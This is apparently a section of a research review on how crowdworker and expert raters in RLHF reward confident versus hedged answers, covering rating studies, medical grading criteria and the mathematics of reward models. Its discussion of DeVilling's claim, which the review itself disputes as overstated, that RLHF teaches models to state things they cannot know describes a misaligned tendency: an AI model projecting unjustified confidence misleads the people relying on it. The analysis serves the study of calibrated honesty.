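Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality rating. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness more than quality. The two models differed in too many other ways for the comparison to settle that, but it does show that an answer can earn a good rating without sounding especially assertive.

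### Errors in confident text

Hosking and colleagues also checked whether a confident manner makes errors harder to notice. They marked errors in a subset of 300 answers themselves and compared their marks with the crowdworkers'. The table gives the share of answers, excluding refusals, that each group marked as containing a factual error.

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
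| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in assertive answers and the fewest in cautious ones, while the crowdworkers found the reverse. The crowdworkers reported errors at a little over half the researchers' rate in cautious answers and about a tenth of it in assertive ones. If the researchers' marks are right, the crowdworkers rated the least accurate style as the most accurate.

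The researchers' percentages are imprecise because the 300 answers were split among five styles. They fit counts of 6 errors in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones. Chance could explain the differences the researchers found between styles. The much larger difference between the researchers and the crowdworkers on assertive answers is less likely to be due to chance. Cautious answers may also have had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

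Hosking and colleagues call their own annotations "expert", in quotation marks, and accept that these are not strictly unbiased. They were language-technology researchers who knew what they were testing but were not specialists in the subjects of the answers, so the study compares quick lay raters with careful ones more than it compares lay raters with experts.

The crowdworkers probably didn't check the answers very carefully. Their instructions told them to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they earned 60 pence per pair of answers at a median rate of more than £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes per pair. In that time, they had to read the prompt and both answers and look for several kinds of error.

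Another result suggests that crowdworkers miss errors because of inattention rather than a lack of knowledge. Some answers misstated information from the prompt, an error that anyone can find by comparing the two texts. Crowdworkers marked this error in 2.6% of assertive answers, while the researchers marked it in 19.3%. For cautious answers, the figures were 8.5% and 14.6%. Hiring experts might therefore not help much if they are given three minutes per pair.

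### Ratings in newer datasets

The closest thing to a replication is *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), which used three more recent collections of human ratings. It included 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between models' answers; 10,000 from MultiPref, which combines experts' and non-experts' judgements; and about 8,000 conversations from PRISM, a dataset about controversial topics with raters from varied backgrounds. For each pair of responses, an AI model marked which one had more of a given trait, and the researchers compared this mark with the human choice.

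Each percentage below, converted from their agreement scores, is how often raters preferred the response with more of the trait when the responses differed on it. A value of 50% means no preference.

| Trait of the response | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes more confident statements | 61.5% | 64.5% | 61.0% |
| Acknowledges limitations or uncertainty more | 41.0% | 53.0% | 48.0% |
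| Is more factually correct | 67.5% | 75.5% | 75.5% |

Raters in all three datasets tended to prefer the more confident response, but only Chatbot Arena shows a clear penalty for acknowledging uncertainty. In the other two, the preference is close to zero.

This result may not conflict with the finding that raters don't favour strengtheners, because the two studies measured different things. Zhou and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I'm certain", while the newer study used an AI model to judge how confident a whole response sounded. Raters may therefore like assertiveness without favouring explicit claims of certainty.

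Raters who favor confident responses could also be partly favoring correct ones. Findeis and colleagues found that the AI model tended to mark the same response as both more factually correct and more confident, though they warn that the model's own biases may exaggerate this link. They stress that their method finds correlations and can't show what raters meant to reward.

Confidence was also hard to label. When two of the researchers marked 101 comparisons by hand, they often disagreed about whether confidence was relevant to a pair. When both thought it was, they chose the same response as more confident only 67% of the time. In a separate comparison of models' styles, the confidence results changed considerably when the researchers replaced a Gemini model with a Claude model as the labeller. The figures in the table are therefore less certain than one would expect from the number of comparisons.

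It isn't clear how far these preferences are specific to lay raters. Experts gave half of the human judgements in MultiPref. Findeis and colleagues found that experts and non-experts favoured the same traits, though non-experts generally favoured them more strongly. The five traits that varied most between the groups, one of which was an AI judge, concerned length, formatting and formality rather than confidence.

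### Do raters punish honesty?

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that human raters penalise answers that admit uncertainty, so RLHF teaches models to speak as if they know. One example is a chatbot that says a package should arrive in three to five business days, although it has no access to shipping data. DeVilling compares such answers to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. The essay's claim is much stronger than any of these datasets supports, and its argument is philosophical, with no new rating data.

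The evidence supports the claim best for refusals. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, refusals lowered quality ratings more than any other fault. In Chatbot Arena, when one response was more of a refusal than the other, raters preferred it only about 12% of the time. But DeVilling groups refusals with hedges and admissions of uncertainty, which raters treat differently from refusals. The response that acknowledged more uncertainty won 41% of the time in Chatbot Arena, and about half the time in MultiPref and PRISM.

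Raters do appear to reward truth when they can recognise it, contrary to DeVilling's further claim that in this kind of training "truth carries no gradient", meaning that a model gains nothing by being right. Factual errors slightly lowered quality scores in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, and in all three newer datasets raters more often than not chose the response marked as more correct. An AI model assigned those marks, and it matched the researchers' own judgements of correctness only 64% of the time, so the exact size of the preference is uncertain.

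However, DeVilling's concern doesn't require a large bias. A small but consistent preference against hedges could have a noticeable effect over a long training run, depending on the reward model, the training method and the raters.

### A taste for confidence or missed errors?

Lay raters might favour confident answers for two reasons. They might prefer the more confident of two answers even when they know both are equally good. Or they might miss more errors in confident text and so believe the confident answer is more accurate.

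The comparison between crowdworkers and researchers is the best direct evidence that raters miss errors, and studies of how raters work make this explanation more plausible. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking to follow annotators' reading and found that they tended to skip the later part of responses. They would miss an error near the end but probably see an "I'm not sure" at the start. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that annotators under time pressure may judge by superficial features. It recommends realistic time limits and an "unsure" option, so that raters who can't judge an answer don't have to invent a preference.

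Missed errors can't easily explain the whole correlation between assertiveness and quality, though. Crowdworkers lowered their ratings only a little when they noticed a factual error, so overlooking one should raise a rating only a little. Much of the difference must come from something else, such as a liking for assertive prose or better content in the assertive answers.

A rater's general opinion of an answer can also influence the errors they report. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the prompt. A poor first impression seems to have made them suspect errors. The same could have happened with cautious answers, where crowdworkers reported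 more factual errors than in ordinary answers while the researchers found fewer. If so, the crowdworkers' accuracy ratings partly reflect a dislike of the tone.

However, the preference data slightly favor plain answers like "It's Nouakchott" over "I'm certain it's Nouakchott", which is the opposite of what we would expect if raters simply liked confidence. If raters have a preference, it seems to be for answers that get on with the task, and it is weak enough that acknowledging uncertainty made little difference in two of the three newer datasets.

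Researchers could separate the explanations by giving raters pairs of answers that have the same content but are worded with different levels of confidence, and telling half of the raters which facts are correct. A preference for the confident version would be a matter of taste if it remained among the informed raters, and a result of missed errors if it disappeared. Experiments in which human judges see reference answers come close to this design.

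What a developer should change depends on why raters reward confidence. If raters miss errors, more time, a reference answer or knowledge of the subject could reduce the reward for unjustified confidence. If they like confident prose, specialists may like it too, and the developer would have to tell raters explicitly to value hedges where they are warranted.

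## Do expert raters reward calibrated hedging?

Specialists are more likely than crowdworkers to notice when a confident answer is wrong, but they may not prefer hedged answers. No known study has asked experts to choose between hedged and unhedged versions of the same AI answers, across both doubtful and solid ones. Indirect evidence comes from the reasons experts give for their choices, the edits doctors make to AI drafts, and the grading criteria doctors write. One survey also asked scientists and laypeople to rate the same hedged claims.

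### What experts look for in an answer

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 freelancers in seven fields, including biology, law and history, each with at least a bachelor's degree in their field. The freelancers compared pairs of long answers, written by people or GPT-3, to questions from Reddit and explained each choice in a paragraph. They reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question.

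The researchers compared 50 of these explanations with 50 by crowdworkers who had judged answers from WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. Experts mentioned factuality in 36 explanations and crowdworkers in 20. Completeness was the deciding reason in 12 expert explanations and 6 crowdworker explanations. Crowdworkers were more likely to choose an answer for its conciseness or specific detail, which they could judge without knowing the subject. For both groups, the most common deciding reason was that an answer was easy to follow.

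The two groups judged different questions and different models, so they can be compared only roughly. The experts also wrote explanations about three times as long, which gave them more room to mention any one quality.

Xu and colleagues didn't vary hedging, but in one of their examples an expert passed over a hedged answer. The question was why people go bald on top but not at the sides. A Reddit user began "Seems unsettled but here's a theory" and explained a single hypothesis. GPT-3 listed hormonal and environmental causes without any such warning. The expert chose GPT-3's answer because it covered more causes, and objected that the Reddit user's one theory "might not be 100 percent accurate", although the user had already given a similar warning. The expert added that both answers had missed genetics. The researchers chose this example to illustrate completeness, and it is weak evidence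 of how often experts react this way.

Experts may also be persuaded by good prose. Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) had specialists in the same seven fields compare GPT-4's answers with the highest-voted Reddit answers to 698 questions. The specialists preferred GPT-4 about 81% of the time. The researchers suggest that its fluent and persuasive style helped, but the specialists also found fewer errors in its answers, so style may not have been the reason. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, agreement among the specialists averaged 0.36 and was 0.01 in physics.

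*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) controlled the answers more tightly. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 write correct and faulty answers to 40 general questions, in versions of about 100 and 50 words. Crowdworkers and 20 "experts" then compared the answers in pairs. The paper reports the results as Elo ratings, a chess rating system in which a larger lead in points predicts more frequent wins.

| Answer | Crowdworkers | "Experts" |
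|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| Long, about three major errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Short, correct | 970 | 1029 |
| Short, about three major errors | 937 | 832 |

Crowdworkers rated short answers with major errors only 33 points below short correct ones, which implies they would prefer the correct answer about 55% of the time, counting ties as half. Experts rated the answers with errors 197 points lower, which implies they would prefer the correct one about 76% of the time. Crowdworkers even rated the long answers with major errors above the short correct ones.

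However, these experts weren't specialists. They held master's degrees from English-speaking countries, and the researchers had removed questions that needed special knowledge. The major errors included advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. The difference probably reflects care or general education, much like the gap that Hosking and colleagues found between crowdworkers and themselves. The experts also rated only 200 comparisons, while the crowdworkers rated 5,280 different pairings.

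Both studies suggest that better-qualified or more careful raters penalize errors more. A model therefore gains less from unjustified confidence, since a confident tone no longer hides its mistakes. This finding doesn't show that the same raters would reward hedging.

### Scientists and laypeople rating the same claims

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, varied hedging and tested 192 laypeople with at most a bachelor's degree and 240 experts with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. Each participant read 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medical journals and rated them from 1 to 5 for credibility, among other things.

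Each conclusion had three forms, and participants saw six conclusions in each form. The first was an unqualified generalisation, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". The second put the finding in the past tense, which ties it to the study. The third added a hedge, either "might" or "the study suggests that".

Peters and colleagues found that hedged conclusions scored 0.14 points lower for credibility than flat ones, in an analysis of ratings by people and two AI models. Experts were generally more sceptical, with psychologists rating the flat generalisations 0.22 points lower than laypeople did and biomedical researchers rating them 0.24 points lower. But the groups did not clearly differ in how they reacted to hedging. The change in rating from flat to hedged conclusions was 0.08 points more favourable among psychologists than among laypeople, and 0.06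 points more favourable among biomedical researchers, and both differences could be due to chance.

This isn't strong evidence that the groups react alike. The reported standard error gives a 95% interval for the psychologists of about −0.02 to 0.19. The upper end is larger than the average penalty for hedging, so experts might penalize hedges as much as laypeople do or hardly at all.

Experts did respond differently to the past tense. Compared with laypeople, psychologists gave past-tense claims 0.11 points more credit relative to unhedged present-tense ones, and biomedical researchers gave them 0.24 points more. "Statins reduced cardiovascular events" contains no hedging words and expresses no doubt, but it is a weaker claim than "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Experts may therefore be rewarding claims that stay within the evidence, which a count of hedging words would miss.

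At the end of the survey, participants chose the best way to report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Of the human participants, 64% chose "this study suggests", 16% the past tense and 6% the flat generalisation. The preference was about the same at all levels of expertise. Many disliked "might", and one complained that a researcher "doesn't need any study at all to say that".

People can find a hedged claim less convincing and still think it is the right thing to write, which may explain why the choices between wordings seem to conflict with the credibility ratings. "Might" also appeared in a third of the hedged conclusions and may have lowered their ratings. Choosing between wordings is closer to what a rater does in RLHF than rating credibility is. The choices suggest that experts and laypeople both prefer a hedge that names the source of the doubt, at least in a report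 of a scientific finding.

The survey can't show whether experts reward *calibrated* hedging. All 18 conclusions came from leading journals, and the researchers didn't vary whether a claim was true or how well the evidence supported it. Each expert also rated claims from both fields, so the experts were sometimes just lay raters with more education, as when a psychologist judged a claim about an HIV drug.

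### The hedges doctors add to AI drafts

Doctors' edits to AI-drafted medical notes show what experts do with hedges in text they sign. In some clinics, software listens to a visit and drafts the notes for the clinician to correct. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared drafts with signed notes from University of California Health, which has piloted two such systems since late 2023. They searched for 536 hedging terms in the passages that clinicians had rewritten.

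Across 62,811 pairs of note sections, edits added hedging to 4,803 sections where the rewritten text had none before, and removed it from 3,135. The researchers also labelled each term as making the text more certain, less certain or neither. Of the 6,568 sections with edits in either direction, 3,440 became less certain, 2,516 became more certain, and in 612 the changes cancelled out.

Clinicians' edits raised the number of hedging terms in the notes from 6,990 to 10,381, but they also made the text longer. In sections with a hedging term before or after editing, the rewritten text grew from an average of 12.75 words to 19.80. The rate of hedging barely changed, from about 5.5 terms per 100 words in the AI drafts to about 5.3 after editing, so the extra length could account for the whole increase in hedging terms.

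Length may also have affected the count of directional edits. The researchers had labelled 386 terms, including "or" and "if", as making text less certain and only 46 as making it more certain, so adding ordinary medical prose to a note will tend to make it score as less certain. But the scoring probably missed some real softening. The most common swap was from "likely" to "possibly", which clinicians made 71 times. "Likely" already counted as a term of uncertainty, and if "possibly" did too, the swap registered as no change.

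Dermatologists' edits also leaned most strongly towards uncertainty, while those of urologists and endocrinologists leaned towards certainty. Specialists as a whole didn't differ significantly from primary care doctors in the direction of their edits. The researchers didn't adjust for differences in patients or note type, but if these habits carry over to rating, the choice of specialists could matter as much as the decision to hire doctors.

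Nobody compared the added hedges with the patients' eventual diagnoses. A clinician who changes "viral infection" to "likely viral infection" may be correcting an overconfident draft or may write "likely" before every diagnosis. There was also no comparison with lay raters.

Clinicians have professional reasons to hedge that have little to do with the chance of error. In earlier interviews that Zhou, Guo and colleagues cite, clinicians said they "tend to hedge more in medicine" and described phrases such as "low suspicion" as legal protection. Hedging also keeps a diagnosis open while tests are pending. A doctor paid to compare two chatbot answers faces no lawsuit over the wording, but may still bring the habit of hedging to the comparison.

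### Physicians' written standards

Physicians state directly what they want a model to do when they write grading criteria. The best-known set belongs to HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. The grader adds up the points for every criterion that the answer meets and divides the sum by the highest possible total (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025, *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*).

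One of HealthBench's seven themes is responding under uncertainty, which means expressing doubt when the clinical situation is ambiguous or the evidence is weak. In one example, a user demands a single final cause for a headache and refuses to give any more information. An answer can earn five points for hedging appropriately and another five for answering the question and recommending professional advice. Ravichandran and colleagues tested their own company's assistant, which received all ten points for a response that said it couldn't diagnose the headache, listed possible causes and advised seeing a professional.

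Neither criterion in this example penalizes excessive caution. HealthBench's emergency referrals theme does cover one form of it, since sending people to emergency care unnecessarily counts as a mistake there.

*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, sets out both when a model should express doubt and when it shouldn't. It gives physicians 73 general criteria to consult when they write more specific ones for each case. Several ask for doubt where doubt is due:

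- probabilistic or conditional wording for things that are really uncertain, such as rare side effects
- "a common cause is disease X" in place of "the common cause is disease X"
- an explanation of why advice based on typical cases may not fit this patient

Others oppose needless caution, such as replacing substance with "please consult a physician", withholding everything because some information is missing, or raising alarm over minor symptoms. When someone needs urgent care, the model should say "immediately" and avoid vague language.

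*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) scores a model's handling of uncertainty out of 5 and gives more points for useful hedges than for empty ones. A model that only says "please consult a doctor" gets 2 points. It gets 3 if it names the source of the doubt, for instance that ruling out a condition requires a chest X-ray. To get 5, it has to separate what is established, probable, possible and unresolved, and suggest a sensible next step where one exists.

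These documents are the best evidence that experts value hedging in the right places, but legal rules complicate that evidence. The *ClinConsensus* list also requires answers to include legal risk warnings when they recommend prescription drugs, state that the advice doesn't replace a professional's opinion, and avoid words like "cure" that break advertising law. A physician who follows these points would reward a disclaimer on every answer about prescription drugs, however likely the answer is to be right.

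A physician may endorse a written rule about hedging but still prefer the more confident of two answers when comparing them. Written criteria can still affect training without such a comparison. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) has an AI write new criteria modeled on HealthBench's, then trains a model on the resulting scores. Under that AI's instructions, accuracy includes acknowledging scientific uncertainty, so the trained model can gain points for a well-placed hedge. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025), training with grading criteria raised a small open model's score on a HealthBench test from 23.4 to 56.4, though the total doesn't show how its hedging changed.

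### Doubt in medicine and doubt in the model

These criteria mostly concern whether the medical question is uncertain, while calibrated hedging depends on whether the model's answer is likely to be wrong. The two often coincide, but a model can be unreliable on a question that any doctor could answer.

Suppose a weak model is right on half of the questions about standard drug doses, so its answers should come with a warning. A physician who knows the right dose sees no reason for doubt and may mark the hedge as needless whenever the model gets the dose right. When the dose is wrong, the physician will probably penalize the error and give little credit for the hedge. The physician knows how settled the medicine is but can't tell from a single answer how often the model gets such questions wrong.

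If the evidence for a treatment is mixed and the model accurately says so, the answer is correct and needs no further hedge. "Trials of this drug have had conflicting results" is a claim about the evidence, and the model can make it with full confidence. A physician will probably approve of it, but a researcher who counts hedging words might record it as an expression of uncertainty.

Expert ratings should be best at rewarding calibrated hedging when the model is unsure about the same questions as experts in the field. When a question has a settled answer, the rater would need to know how often the model answers similar questions correctly to judge whether its hedging is calibrated. Even a specialist doesn't have that information when comparing two answers.

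### When physicians disagree about uncertain cases

If experts disagree about hedges, their ratings give the model inconsistent feedback. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a given criterion. At least two physicians graded each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

For the prompts about uncertainty, physicians had separately decided as a group which kind of uncertainty was present. Reducible uncertainty comes from missing details or ambiguous phrasing. *ClinAlign* (2026), which uses similar categories, describes it as something follow-up questions can resolve. Irreducible uncertainty remains no matter what the user says. In *ClinAlign*, it covers cases that require a test or an in-person examination, while Borgohain and Mariathas describe it as genuine medical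 ambiguity.

| Type of uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds that physicians disagreed on a grade were 2.55 times as high when the prompt was missing information as when it had no uncertainty. When the uncertainty was irreducible because the medicine itself was ambiguous, the odds ratio was 1.01 (95% interval 0.82 to 1.25), so physicians graded those answers about as consistently as answers to prompts with no uncertainty.

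A plausible explanation is that doctors agree the model should say so when medicine has no firm answer, but disagree about what it should do when a detail is missing. One doctor may want the model to ask for the detail, while another may want a provisional answer that covers each possibility. The analysis didn't test this explanation. Overall, disagreement was lowest for the uncertainty theme (19.2%) and highest for the context-seeking theme (30.0%) among the seven themes.

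The physicians graded against criteria that already specified what a good answer should do. Their agreement suggests that trained raters can recognise an appropriate hedge when told to look for one. It doesn't show that they would choose the hedged answer when comparing answers without such criteria. Agreement is also high when an answer is plainly good or bad, so the answers to questions with irreducible uncertainty may have been easier to grade.

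The type of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Differences in physicians' strictness account for just 2.4% of the variation in grades. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, overall disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points, so a developer can't fix the disagreement by dismissing a few unusual raters.

They also tested whether physicians disagreed less on cases in their own specialty, and found no effect. This test bears directly on the value of subject knowledge, but it was weak because they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician usually graded, and an AI model had assigned those cases to specialties.

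### Are the experts themselves calibrated?

Experts who are too sure of their own judgement will reward miscalibrated hedging. For example, a doctor who feels 95% sure of a diagnosis but is right only 75% of the time in such cases would find "probably" too timid and the plain statement correct. Training on the doctor's choices would make the model overconfident too.

Measuring experts' calibration requires their stated confidence on many questions with known answers. The studies of expert raters described here didn't collect that data, but they do report rater agreement, which limits how confident experts can reasonably be.

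Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists examining breast biopsies reached 75.3% agreement overall, but only 48% for atypia, an abnormality on the border between harmless and cancerous tissue. In another study they cite, pathologists looked at the same slides twice and, for atypia, repeated their first diagnosis only 53% of the time.

If each slide has one correct diagnosis, two different readings can't both be right. Even if every repeated diagnosis was correct, the average accuracy across both readings could be no higher than

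$$0.53 + \frac{0.47}{2} \approx 0.77$$

A pathologist who felt 90% sure of such readings on average would be overconfident by at least 13 points. The accuracy could be much lower, because a pathologist can make the same mistake twice. But these figures don't include how sure the pathologists felt. If they thought their atypia diagnoses had about a 50% chance of being right, they may have been well calibrated despite being inconsistent.

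The figures also show why the difficulty of a case matters more than the rater's title. A pathologist who judges clear slides reliably can still judge borderline ones poorly, and borderline cases are where a hedge is most useful. Without other information, several independent opinions would be a better guide to how much doubt is warranted than one expert's impression of a hedge.

### A comparison that existing data might allow

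Researchers may be able to make a first direct test with existing data, because the MultiPref dataset contains choices by both experts and non-experts. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), MultiPref's developers recruited 189 annotators online and asked whether they had a bachelor's or graduate degree, partly to determine their expertise. Findeis and colleagues found that both groups favoured similar traits, but they didn't compare answers with warranted hedges to answers with unwarranted ones.

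To test whether experts reward calibrated hedging, someone would have to find pairs of answers in which only one hedges, and have specialists check which answers are correct. If experts do reward it, they should choose the hedged answer more often than lay raters do when that answer is wrong or the question is unsettled, and no more often when a plain answer would have been justified. The two answers in each pair should also be similarly accurate, so that a preference for the right answer isn't mistaken for a preference about hedging.

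The analysis would need to match each rater's training to the subject of the question. Expert and non-expert raters should also have received the same instructions, because developers can tell labelers to reward humility. The main obstacle may be a shortage of suitable examples. In the older preference datasets that Zhou, Hwang and colleagues searched, only about one text in twenty contained a weakener (a phrase that expresses uncertainty), and few of those would be in a response pair suitable for the test.

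## How does the mix of raters set how confident a model sounds?

Lay and expert raters may want different things from a hedge, but a model trained on both learns from their combined choices. Without a direct experiment on the rater mix, we can best infer its effect from the standard mathematics of RLHF, which shows what should happen under given assumptions, and from experiments on other traits, which test parts of the argument.

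### From choices to scores

The usual formula for turning score differences into predicted preferences is called the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose raters compare a hedged and a plain version of the same answer, and a share q of them choose the hedged one. Training then fits the scores so that

$$r_{\text{hedged}} - r_{\text{plain}} = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If raters split evenly, the hedged and unhedged versions score the same. If 60% choose the hedged version, it scores 0.41 points higher, and if 40% choose it, it scores 0.41 points lower.

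The formula doesn't include who made each choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't given to the reward model, and its standard example is a rater's identity. According to *PEBS* (2026), pooling choices this way produces a reward model that fits an average rater who matches no actual person.

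### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Lay raters can't tell whether the answer is right, so they choose the hedged version 40% of the time either way. Experts choose it 20% of the time when the answer is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. The lay figure is close to the 41% measured in Chatbot Arena for responses that acknowledge more uncertainty. There is no comparable measurement for experts, so their figures are based on the assumption that they prefer calibrated hedging.

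Let e be the share of choices that experts make and p the chance that the answer is right. The value of p applies to a group of questions that look alike to the reward model, which can't tell the right answers in the group from the wrong ones. The share of raters who choose the hedged version is then

$$q = 0.4(1-e) + e(0.8 - 0.6p)$$

The hedged version gets the higher score only if q is above one half, which requires

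$$p < \frac{2}{3} - \frac{1}{6e}$$

If experts make a quarter of the choices, the hedge never wins, however doubtful the answer. If they make half, it wins when the answer has less than a one-in-three chance of being right. If they make all of them, it wins when that chance is less than one in two.

These limits depend heavily on how much lay raters dislike hedges. In the older preference datasets, texts with a weakener won about 47% of the time. If we use 47% instead of 40% in the example, the hedge wins whenever p is below 0.35 if a quarter of the raters are experts. It wins on the most doubtful answers if more than about 9% are experts.

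### How a small majority becomes a habit

In the last step of RLHF, even a slightly higher score for the plain version can determine which version the model gives. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with raters who split 51% to 49%. A model trained only to maximise the score would give the majority's answer every time.

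The usual penalty for straying from the starting model, called the KL penalty, softens this effect. It has a weight, β. If the starting model hedges with probability h₀, the best trade-off between score and penalty is to hedge with probability h, where

$$\frac{h}{1-h} = \frac{h_0}{1-h_0}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive an equivalent formula and report that β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. Training therefore raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. If β is 0.1 and the model starts out equally likely to produce either version, then after training the version that 80% of raters prefer appears 99.9999% of the time. The same holds for direct preference optimisation.

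The table shows how often the trained model hedges in the invented example. The figures come from the formula, with β at 0.1 and a starting model that hedges half the time.

| Chance that the answer is right | A quarter of choices from experts | Half from experts | All from experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 94% | over 99% |
| 33% | 12% | 50% | 98% |
| 50% | 5% | 12% | 50% |
| 90% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

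In the 33% row, raters chose the hedged version 45%, 50% and 60% of the time. This 15-point difference in their choices produces a difference of more than 80 points in the model's behavior.

Amplification can be good for calibrated hedging. The model trained only on experts' choices hedges on nearly all the answers that have a one-in-three chance of being right and on almost none of those that have a 90% chance, so readers can use its hedges to decide which answers to check. The model trained on choices from a mix of raters, a quarter of them experts, omits most of the hedges on the less reliable answers.

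Soft Preference Learning, a method proposed by Slocum and colleagues, can weaken the amplification. It splits the KL penalty into one part that rewards varied output and another that keeps the model close to its starting point. At one setting, if the starting model is equally likely to hedge or not, the trained model reproduces the raters' split, so it would hedge 45%, 50% and 60% of the time in the 33% row. That makes sense for political opinions, where a model should arguably reflect the range of views, but the drawback for hedges is that equally doubtful answers would get a warning or not at random. With experts alone, the model would hedge on 60% of the answers in the 33% row and 26% of those in the 90% row, which is a much weaker signal of doubt than the amplified one.

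The least realistic assumption is that the starting model hedges half the time. If it hedges 5% of the time instead, training on experts alone raises that to 75% in the 33% row, rather than 98%. If experts make half the choices, the model still hedges 5% of the time. For it to hedge half the time, raters would have to choose the hedged version 57% of the time.

Real models can start out even more lopsided. Xiao and colleagues drew random pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and found that the model often assigned one response a much higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. Under the formula, a model that never hedges at the start of RLHF won't learn to, whatever the raters choose, so the training before RLHF could matter as much as the rater mix.

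The formula describes the result of perfect optimisation. Developers often stop before that point, and reward models make errors, so the table is a guide to the direction and possible size of the effect.

### Pooling more than two answers

Raters compare two answers at a time, but the reward model scores every possible answer on one scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with plentiful data and all pairs compared equally often, these scores rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders answers by their average chance of beating the others.

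A second invented example shows why this matters for hedging. Raters compare a plain answer, a hedged answer and a refusal, all responding to a question whose correct answer is uncertain. Lay raters make 60% of the choices and experts make 40%. Lay raters prefer the responses in the order listed, while experts like the hedged answer best and the plain answer least. Each row shows how often an answer wins.

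| Answer | Against plain | Against hedged | Against refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Hedged | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The hedged answer gets the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer the plain one, because it wins every comparison with the refusal. The fitted reward model predicts that raters will prefer the hedged answer to the plain one 58% of the time, but they actually do so 40% of the time. With β at 0.1 and a model that starts out equally likely to give each answer, the trained model would hedge about 95% of the time. If raters had compared only the plain and hedged answers, it would hedge about 2% of the time. The rater mix is the same in both cases, so a developer can change how often a model hedges by changing only which answers raters compare.

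Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the lay raters in the example pretended to prefer a refusal to the hedged answer, the plain answer would win.

Pooled comparisons also don't record how strong each preference is. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes. Most of them prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so training removes information that a minority badly needs. Similarly, an expert who knows that a confident wrong dose could harm a patient gets one vote, the same as a lay rater who finds the version without the hedging slightly easier to read. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average strength of preference from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Numerical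 ratings can in principle reveal it.

Pooling raters' scores does less harm when the raters differ only by random noise that affects all answers alike, because the scores then usually rank the answers correctly. If lay and expert raters judge hedges differently, that difference would be systematic, so the scores couldn't be relied on to rank the answers correctly.

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues built a reward model that gives each answer a spread of scores instead of a single one. They trained it on Anthropic's chatbot data, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, the text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on the helpfulness ratings alone, and 53% when it was trained on both kinds. A similar drop after a developer added expert ratings would suggest that the experts and the other raters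 applied different standards.

### Do models take after their raters?

The closest known experiment compares raters by demographic group rather than by expertise. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. They trained separate copies of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, then used GPT-4o-mini to score the results.

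Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Training on one group's toxicity ratings didn't measurably change emotional awareness, or the reverse.

So differences between raters can survive training, which supports the claim about the rater mix. The effects are far smaller than the swings in the invented example, but the researchers measured average scores over many answers, whereas the formula predicts how often a model chooses one of two wordings. The experiment therefore doesn't test the formula. The researchers also didn't compare specialists with lay people or measure hedging.

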